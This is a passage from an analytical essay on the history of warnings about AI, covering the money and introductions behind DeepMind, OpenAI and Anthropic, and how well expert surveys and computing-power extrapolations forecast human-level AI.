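Eliot's chapter already contains much of the modern discussion, including the objection that machines are only tools. But Eliot was probably not making a forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Small, 2020), the literary scholar Helen Small reads the chapter as a parody in which neither man reasons well. Theophrastus leaps from one coin-weighing machine to machines that can do anything, and he is certain where processes he knows nothing about will lead. Small thinks Eliot was right about how people would argue about AI, not about the technology. That makes the chapter weaker as a warning but, if anything, better evidence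 that the worry was common, since there is little point in parodying something nobody says. Eliot took her title from Edward Bulwer Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871).

After the Second World War, scientists took up the worry. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, and he mentioned Butler. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, had drafted an article in 1949 for the New York Times, which never printed it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes the draft, in which Wiener compared machines to genies and wrote that they would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". Bostrom illustrated the same problem with his paperclip factory fifty years later.

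Wiener returned to the subject in a speech to American scientists in late 1959, which he published the next year. He granted that Butler's prophecy had not come true but thought that machines had since become far more capable. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he argued, and complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing "which has not been put in". (Samuel had himself written a program that learned to play draughts better than he could.)

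In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, a phrase Yudkowsky credits to him. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, so the missed dates also have a long history.

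### Why somebody is always early

When people repeat a warning every ten or fifteen years, almost any boom will come about a decade after one version of it, and that version will look like foresight even if none of them had any idea of the timing. Suppose the breakthrough in neural networks had come in 1960 instead of 2012. Wiener's draft and Turing's lecture would have preceded it by eleven and nine years, and people would now be asking whether Wiener and Turing were prophets. If it had come in 1975, they would be asking about Good, and if it had come in 2003, about Vinge.

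This works less well further back, because there is a long gap after Eliot, although Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers exterminate humanity, appeared in 1920. But the expert-systems boom of the 1980s is one real case. It came fifteen to twenty years after Good's paper, and it would be odd to say that Good had foreseen it. Nobody looks for people who predicted that boom, because it ended.

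The Singularity Institute also kept repeating its warning, so the warning would have come before a boom in 2006, 2009 or 2020, as it did before the one in 2012.

An essay from the Social Science Research Council sets "AI doomers" beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. The list supports the case for luck by showing how often people make such predictions. But most of its entries are religious, and they name a date without describing any process that people could examine. The list can also include only failed predictions, because nobody would be around to record a correct one. Freethink's article similarly says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. But his most dire prophecy was a conditional warning about machines that outthink their owners, and no such machines existed in 1960.

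Readers of *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a LessWrong post that reprints Eliot's chapter, debated what the argument's age implies. One argued that if people could state the core worry in the nineteenth century, it can't really rest on technical knowledge of today's systems. Another replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and this did nothing to discredit the Wright brothers. The two were partly talking about different claims. A sensible Victorian with no expertise could have seen that machines cleverer than people might be dangerous, and given that a modest probability. But a person needs to know something about the machines to say that disaster is likely or close.

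That distinction seems right, and it means the early advocates deserve less credit for thinking of the danger, since they inherited the idea. But they can claim to have taken it more seriously than the people they got it from. Theophrastus says of his own arguments that "Nobody really holds them", and compares them to walking on one's head for a show. Turing, Wiener and Good were more serious, but none of them left behind a group of people trying to work out how to control such a machine. No organisation was ready to argue that the danger deserved research when the expert-systems boom came, whereas in 2012 two were, with staff, papers and a community of readers.

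AI may have been too small a field in 1965 to support anyone who worried about it full time. Even so, luck is a poor explanation of why several dozen people gave up careers for an unpopular idea during a slump, which Eliot's narrator had not done. Luck better explains when they began, which had more to do with Yudkowsky's age, the mood of the dot-com years and a mistaken fear of nanotechnology than with events in AI laboratories.

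## The case that the warnings helped to cause the boom

In February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman credited him with getting many people interested in human-level AI and with helping DeepMind raise money when that goal was far outside respectable opinion. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start openai". The compliment was partly a jab, since Yudkowsky had been accusing people like Altman of bringing about human extinction. But Altman took part in the decision to start OpenAI, so his account is some evidence that Yudkowsky influenced it.

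If he is right, the warnings came before the boom partly because they helped to cause it. Anyone who argues that AI could end the world is also saying that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners were more interested in the power than in the danger. If a columnist predicted a run on a bank and his readers rushed to withdraw their money, his forecast would be correct, but it would not show that he understood the bank's accounts.

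### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg is the earliest link between the advocates and a major AI company. He received a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian namesake, worth $10,000 according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*. In 2009, as a researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy. They and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, were soon looking for money to build human-level AI.

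millicosm, in *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes how they found it. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation that drew on more than eighty interviews, also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million, which made him DeepMind's first major investor.

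Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an important early funder of AI safety, is often named alongside Thiel in accounts of DeepMind's funding. He has corrected those accounts in an online exchange under the heading *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund invested in the second and third rounds, not the first, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Elon Musk invested in DeepMind because he was worried about AI. Around 2012, over lunch at SpaceX, he told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. According to *THE CONTROL KEY*, a TIME article, Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and promptly put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor it.

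The advocates supplied DeepMind with introductions and early money, but probably not with the idea. Legg told TIME that he became convinced human-level AI was coming when he read a book by Ray Kurzweil while working as a software engineer, so he went back to university to study AI. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, and would presumably have tried other investors if Thiel had turned him down. But he might not have found one, because few people wanted to fund human-level AI in 2010. Thiel liked the investment partly because it was so unfashionable.

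### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Musk and Altman both read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In October 2014, a few months after the book came out, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". It is hard to say how much of Musk's worry came from the book, since Hassabis had alarmed him about two years earlier.

Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI makes Altman's thinking easier to document. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of non-profit. People planning an ordinary product do not usually begin by asking whether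 humanity could be stopped from making it. Altman may have chosen this opening to suit Musk, a rich man whose fears were well known, but the email is still better evidence than anything the two men have said since they fell out.

At his birthday party in July 2015, Musk argued about AI with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk testified at the trial in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because of this insult. Altman's email is older than the party, so the insult can't be the whole explanation. Musk also had a legal interest in presenting OpenAI as a safety project, because he was accusing it of betraying its founding mission. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected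 his claims in May without ruling on their merits, so the verdict doesn't settle what the founders intended. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes pre-trial evidence that Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would.

By then DeepMind belonged to Google, which had bought it in 2014, and the founders of OpenAI distrusted Hassabis as well as Page. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 email in which Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that Hassabis meant to reach human-level AI first and use the lead to get safety right, and that OpenAI's founding wrecked the plan (reported by Windows Central). The plan might not have worked anyway,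 but a second laboratory made it much harder.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, led OpenAI's work on GPT-3. He thought that OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, which brought in $1 billion, was making the company too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and others asked the board to remove Altman and left when that failed. In 2021 about fifteen of them started Anthropic, intending to build the same kind of AI under much tighter controls.

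Some of Anthropic's funding came from people worried about AI. Timelines records that the team behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund also paid for AI safety work, led a very large investment in Anthropic in 2022. FTX collapsed that November. Amazon and Google later invested a combined $6 billion in Anthropic.

Fear of AI risk kept leading people to start new AI companies. Musk and Altman did not trust Google with powerful AI, and Amodei's group stopped trusting Altman with it. People who had never heard the warnings might have started rival companies for ordinary commercial reasons, but they would have had no reason to think that humanity's survival might depend on who won.

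### What the warnings cannot explain

AlexNet came from Geoffrey Hinton's group, not from any of these companies. Hinton had been working on neural networks since long before the Singularity Institute existed, and his motive had little to do with the advocates. When Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The exchange appears in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history.

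Large companies also recognised AlexNet's value without the advocates' help. Soon after the result, the Chinese internet company Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million. Hinton turned it down and organised an auction between Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind dropped out quickly. Microsoft quit when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million, then quit again. Hinton's group stopped the auction at $44 million, while the bids were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google. The final price was about twenty times what Thiel had invested in DeepMind two years earlier.

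The auction also changed DeepMind. Hassabis had always told his staff that the company would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology safe. Once he saw what large companies would pay for researchers, he decided he had to sell. Facebook offered the founders more money than Google but would not accept their conditions, a ban on military use and an independent ethics board. In this case, the boom influenced the people who were worried about AI, rather than the reverse. Anyone who argues that the warnings caused the boom has to start after 2012 and explain why AI grew as fast as it did from there.

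### Scaling and the chatbots

henryaj makes that argument in his 2026 essay on whether it was worse to be right about AI. Effective altruists worried about AI risk, he says, supplied two things that the boom needed.

One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he credits to Amodei and Paul Christiano. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Its inventors wanted to make AI do what people intend. The method also turned a program that continued any text plausibly into an assistant that people would use.

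The other was the discovery of scaling laws, regular relations between the size of a language model's training run and how well the model performs. These let a company estimate what a much larger model could do before training it. henryaj thinks nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without them.

He also quotes the journalist Karen Hao on how GPT-3 came about. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics processors, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many of his colleagues doubted that this would work, and some preferred to scale up in smaller steps, but OpenAI's other leaders backed him.

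OpenAI's bet on scaling is the best evidence that the warnings had influence, because the bet was far from obvious. *Book review* judges that DeepMind underestimated scaling in about 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. Bill Gates doubted that large language models could work and told Altman he would remain sceptical until one passed an advanced school biology test, which GPT-4 did in August 2022 with one mistake in sixty questions. If a few people at OpenAI had not been convinced that human-level AI was possible and urgent, somebody else would have had to make the same bet, and few others were willing to in 2019.

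It is harder to show that the worry, rather than the ambition, mattered. Amodei pushed for scale because, according to Hao, he saw it as the fastest route to human-level AI, and a person can want human-level AI without fearing it. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to help found OpenAI, had worked on AlexNet as Hinton's student, so he had already seen what a bigger network could do.

### Would it have happened anyway?

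henryaj concedes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, and "perhaps all this would have happened anyway". Google is the obvious candidate. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Metz and colleagues write that by 2020 people at Google, as well as at OpenAI, thought language models might lead to human-level AI. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview and so a weak source, Google had working chatbots in 2022 but held them back until OpenAI released one. It put out its own chatbot, Bard, within months of ChatGPT, which it could hardly have done from a standing start.

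That is good evidence that the technology was coming, but weaker evidence that it was coming so soon, because a company with a chatbot may hold it back for years if it sees no reason to release it. Anthropic also had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and showed it only to selected users. OpenAI then rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch. A few months later Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime".

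Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer counters that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed on nuclear weapons, and thinks Musk and Altman started the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. henryaj is also doubtful about the Chinese threat. He says American companies raced to stay ahead of China, but a Chinese laboratory has now released a model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's for a fraction of the price, so the racing may simply have given China something to catch up with.

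Henryaj compares the effective altruists with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard first tried to keep the idea quiet, and pressed the American government to build the weapon only when he believed the Germans were building one. Henryaj suggests that the people worried about AI skipped the first stage. Altman did mention the Manhattan Project within a few lines of his first email on the subject, though the rival he had in mind was Google. But the advocates could not have kept the technology secret, because Hinton's group published its method, and at least three large companies were bidding for the people who knew how to use it before OpenAI existed.

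There is also a defence of the influence. Timelines lists a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017. A commenter in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* calls it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy ever made. He says the purpose was a seat on OpenAI's board, which gave safety-minded people some influence over a company that would have existed without them. The same reasoning applies to DeepMind and Anthropic. If somebody was going to build this technology, it was better for people who had thought about the danger to do it. Altman made the same argument in 2015. Its weakness is that everyone who accepts it has a reason to join the race, and each new entrant makes it harder for the others to slow down.

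The warnings probably had a large effect on who built advanced AI, but changed when it arrived by a few years at most. Deep learning had already started to work, several rich companies wanted it, and computing power was getting cheaper regardless of the warnings. Thiel's £1.4 million and Musk's fears could speed up a method that worked, but they couldn't have made a bad one work. Forecasts that AI would become important at about this time therefore deserve somewhat less credit, because a few of the people who believed them helped to make them true, but this takes very little away from the broader claim that AI would become important at all.

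## How experts forecast AI by judgement before 2012

Most people who named a date for human-level AI before 2012 were guessing. Some calculated the date, usually by projecting computing power, but many relied on their feel for the field and gave no other reason. Opinion surveys, the other common source of dates, collected the same kind of guess from a few dozen people at once. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018 and reports 19 surveys, the oldest from 1972.

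AI forecasters had almost no way to learn from their mistakes. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts she knows how far to trust her judgement. Someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2015 had to wait twenty-five years to check that one forecast.

### Ninety-five dates

Researchers at two of the early advocates' own institutes studied this record. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute found that 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI. The others included claims that AI was impossible or would need a new theory of knowledge.

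Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster named one. He counted a survey of several experts as one forecast, at the median answer. Some people had predicted a slightly weaker machine or a superintelligent one, and he left their dates unadjusted because the two groups were about the same size. He also had to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

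The dates experts forecast were often fifty years apart. If the experts had known much about the timing, their answers should have been closer together.

Forecasters agreed more about how many years away AI was when they made their forecasts. An old joke says that AI is always about twenty years away, and Armstrong and Sotala found some truth in it. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. That distance suits forecasters because it makes the work sound relevant, but nobody will check the forecast during their current careers.

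I. J. Good's forecasts for a useful artificial brain stayed roughly twenty years ahead. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, records that in 1959 Good guessed it would take about twenty years. In 1962 he guessed 1978, which was sixteen years away, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, which was twenty-four years away.

This habit supports the case for luck, since somebody will have said "twenty years" twenty years before AI comes, whenever that is.

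Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering weak evidence, which seems right for about a third of the forecasts. They also compared these forecasts with fifteen whose dates had passed and noticed an "uncanny similarity" in how far ahead people had looked. I put less weight on that comparison, because they judged the similarity from graphs, and forecasts that looked too far ahead could not have failed by 2012.

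They tested another popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

### A mistake in the spreadsheet

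The most striking conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts'. That conclusion rested on a mistake, which Katja Grace (2016) described in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

The database recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. One of the eight possible entries for method was "expert authority", which Armstrong and Sotala apparently read as meaning that the forecaster was an expert. It seems to have covered both experts who gave a hunch without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Good were all counted as experts for some forecasts and non-experts for others, so the comparison between the two groups was partly between these men and themselves. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and said he was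 embarrassed, but pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again by type of forecaster, and this time the groups differed. Researchers trying to build general AI put it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their forecasts, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. Nearly a quarter of the forecasts by other AI researchers were more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse, but the people most committed to general AI seem to have expected it soonest. This could mean that they understood it better or that optimists had chosen to work on it.

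The correction leaves most of the paper unchanged, including the wide disagreement, the clustering and the test of the Maes-Garreau law. It removes the claim that expertise made no difference, which the authors had already repeated in a 2014 follow-up.

### Why guesses about AI go wrong

The other half of Armstrong and Sotala's argument drew on psychologists' studies of which tasks experts do well, not on the database. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they agree about what they are looking at, when they can break the problem into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. Forecasting human-level AI meets almost none of these conditions. Human-level AI will arrive only once, nobody has seen it, and researchers disagree about what it would be. Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasters could improve their chances by splitting the problem up or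 making interim predictions that somebody could check, and they were surprised by how few had done so.

They also distinguished "grind" from insight. People are fairly good at predicting the results of steady work by large numbers of engineers, and even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually come out close to the announced date. But mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture, because nobody knows when the necessary idea will come. If AI needed new ideas, and nobody knew which ones, then any predicted date for it needed a very wide margin of error. AlexNet was mostly grind, since its makers gave an old design more pictures and faster processors, but few people in 2005 had good reason to think that the idea they needed was already twenty years old.

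Choosing experts by their credentials did not solve the problem either. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the scientists who founded the field at the 1956 Dartmouth conference with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised it from outside in the 1960s. The scientists should have been more reliable by any reasonable standard, but Dreyfus turned out to be right about the methods of the time. His case gives some support to the people who worried about AI early, who were also outsiders, although Dreyfus was right to expect less of AI than the insiders did.

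### Whose forecasts survive

A collection of old forecasts shows what a field believed only if it is a fair sample. Muehlhauser examined a tidied version of the Singularity Institute's database and found that three groups accounted for about 70% of its 65 individual forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 with a mixed set of people, including a Fields medallist, a historian and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

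Yudkowsky belonged to that circle of futurists, his institute paid for the search, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong. Muehlhauser notes that searchers from the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts. So the usual picture of what "experts" expected comes partly from the early advocates and their friends.

Some early AI scientists were wildly optimistic, though Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate their optimism. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but he went on to say that people would keep an advantage in rough manual work and in services that depend on meeting face to face. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky in Life magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky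 said that Darrach had made the quotation up, but Armstrong and Sotala's database still lists him under "expert authority".

After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades, partly because they remembered the field's earlier embarrassment. By 1977 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, was giving a range of five to 500 years. The search behind the database found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were projections of computing power. Even the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that companies could sell. When the early advocates began to give dates around 2000, hardly any mainstream forecasters were left to disagree with them.

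### The survey of 1972

A survey represents a field's views better than a collection of quotations does, because it also reaches people who would not have volunteered a prediction. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* notes that surveys tend to give slightly later dates than public statements do, perhaps for this reason.

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a poll on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the results the next year. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later.

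The 27% had missed by 1992. Grace observed in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of the forecasts had still not been proved wrong. The middle group ran out of time in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing is interesting, but ChatGPT in its first weeks could not match an adult at most things, so only the 42% could still be right. Their forecast was the easiest to defend, since "more than fifty years" has no end date. Even so, the largest group in a poll taken sixteen years after the field began was more cautious than people usually remember early AI researchers being.

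Michie's respondents also considered the risk that machines might eventually take over human affairs. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, but most of the rest called it substantial and a few called it overwhelming. So nearly half saw a serious risk 28 years before the Singularity Institute opened, which makes the 2009 Asilomar panel's reassuring report look less like the settled view of people who built AI. But their answers had no visible effect, and Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the timing of human-level AI until 2005.

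### The surveys of 2005 to 2013

Several small surveys followed, and Müller and Bostrom ran the last of them. The figures below come from their *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*.

| Year | Who answered | Replies | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Technology experts | 26 | 2085 |
| 2006 | Conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, Dartmouth | 123 | More than 50 years away |
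| 2007 | Readers of a futurist's blog | 888 | 2030–2050 |
| 2009 | Conference on artificial general intelligence | 21 | 2040 |
| 2011 | Future of Humanity Institute conference | 35 | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 170 | 2040 |

The organisers each defined their target differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The date in the 2009 row, for example, is for passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. The same respondents gave 2030 for a machine that could pass a nine-year-old's exams and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-quality research.

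The surveys differed most in who attended the meetings where they were held. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth, where many of the field's most prominent researchers voted, 41% said machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Three years later, at a conference for people who wanted to build such machines, the median answer was about thirty years. Coefficient Giving notes that the participants in most of these surveys were either mostly not AI scientists or enthusiasts for human-level AI.

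For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) handed out a questionnaire at the Future of Humanity Institute's own conference in January 2011, and about 41% of those present returned it. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150 of a machine that could replace people "in virtually all cognitive tasks". Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take these forecasts with a large grain of salt, because the audience had selected itself. They also asked whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! the following month, which was about the only question in any of these surveys that the respondents could soon check. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won.

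Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to reach a broader range of people. They wrote to participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited living authors in the field. Of these 549 people, 170 replied. They were asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The most cited authors gave 2050 for a 50% chance, but only 29 of them answered. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that such machines would be extremely bad for humanity, and the most cited authors gave 8%.

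The median forecasts of 2040 or 2050 have not been proved wrong and may turn out to be quite good. But two of the surveys came from the institute most interested in AI risk, and people who knew the organisers were the most likely to answer. The reply rate was 65% at the general AI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had helped to host, and 10% in Greece.

### What the surveys asked about neural networks

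The organisers seldom asked how people would build human-level AI. In 2009 the participants strongly favoured designs that combined several approaches. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom asked only how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected a machine very close to biology, 12 expected one inspired by it, and 12 expected one that was entirely artificial. A neural network could plausibly count as either of the last two.

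Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, and let people tick as many of seventeen answers as they liked. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 39.6%, behind cognitive science, integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from the study of the brain. Faster hardware got 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%, so the three ingredients of AlexNet were all in the upper part of the list, though none stood out. Nearly a third of respondents ticked "completely unknown" methods.

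The first of these questionnaires went out in November 2012 and the last in May 2013. The Toronto team had already won the ImageNet contest with AlexNet by then, but most respondents still did not tick neural networks. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one expert objected that the list should have included machine learning rather than neural networks specifically. Stuart Russell commented that "Current progress is rapid" and that the field needed to take itself seriously.

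None of the organisers' published questions was about when neural networks would start to outperform other methods. Answers to that question from 2006 would be more useful today than all the predicted dates for human-level AI combined, because we could check them.

### Too slow instead of too fast

Once the boom was under way, forecasters began to underestimate progress instead, at least in language. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, how well AI would do on two sets of exam questions by June 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence reported the results in 2023. On a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, where the best score had been 44%, they expected 57% and the best model got 68%. On competition mathematics, where the best score had been about 7%, they expected about 13%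 and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for mathematics was lower than theirs, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even less.

Machine-learning researchers made similar errors in surveys. Their 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, although they expected too much progress in robotics and game-playing and too little in language. In mid-2022 they thought AI was years away from writing a decent high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. In a tournament that year, experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost $100–180 million, a sum that companies passed long before then.

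Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a contest that Open Philanthropy commissioned on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers, and over the whole set the errors balanced out. They did only a little better than chance. Forecasting AI was therefore hard even with deadlines of a year or two, prize money and regular feedback, none of which the forecasters of 2005 had.

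### Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy

People who worried about AI risk were also surprised by the speed of progress, and have since argued about who was least wrong. In 2025 Yudkowsky publicly accused Open Philanthropy of having relied on bad forecasts. His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, which used the brain's computing power to estimate a median date of about 2050. He also objected to a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at around 5%. Yudkowsky said staff had told him these reports represented the organisation's view, and that anyone who wanted its money had to argue on those terms. He asked whether people with shorter timelines and greater fears had controlled substantial funds at any point before ChatGPT.

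People familiar with the organisation replied that they had. They said that many of the staff expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report, and that most of the safety grants were aimed at futures in which AI came early and was dangerous. Both accounts rest largely on memory, so an outsider cannot easily choose between them.

Cotra's defenders had a stronger argument that, even if Open Philanthropy's forecasts were too slow, most other people's were much slower. In her report, Cotra forecast the first billion-dollar training run for 2025, whereas superforecasters two years later expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy, once gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it 16%, which was better but still meant he thought it unlikely. AI systems reached the gold-medal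 standard in 2025.

We also can't yet say that 2050 was wrong, because Cotra was forecasting software that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year, and nothing has done that yet. Yudkowsky published no rival forecast that people could score in the same way, though in 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that making it bigger would not be enough for human-level AI, and that whatever else was needed might take surprisingly long.

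He answered this criticism by saying that nobody knew the date, and that admitting this would have been better than publishing an elaborate estimate built on false premises. If people insisted on knowing which way Cotra had erred, he was willing to say that her date was too late. Armstrong and Sotala had made a similar recommendation in 2012, when they called for much more uncertainty about any date for AI.

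## How AI was forecast from trends in computing power

A few forecasters estimated how much computing the human brain does, looked at how fast computers were improving, and worked out when a computer would catch up. This method, hardware extrapolation, is the best challenge to the idea that nobody foresaw when AI would arrive. Its best-known users, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, pointed to the 2020s and 2030s when much of the field thought this silly. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea that human-level AI was a few decades away and found a few centuries more believable.

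### The calculation

The forecaster needs a starting year, the speed of computers in that year, the speed that the brain's work would require, and the time computers take to double in speed. The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the required speed divided by the current speed, so:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(required speed ÷ current speed)

Suppose a researcher's computer did 10⁹ operations a second in 1998, about twice what Moravec estimated was available to AI programs that year. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, computers have to become 100,000 times faster, which is 16.6 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, that takes about 25 years, until 2023. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, computers need 26.6 doublings, which takes until 2038.

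A thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only fifteen years. The method is attractive because a forecaster can be badly wrong about neuroscience and still predict a date in the right part of the century.

The doubling time adds more uncertainty. Moravec estimated that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every twelve months by the late 1990s. The lower brain estimate gives a date of about 2015 if capacity doubles every twelve months, and 2031 if it doubles every two years. The higher estimate gives 2051 with a two-year doubling time.

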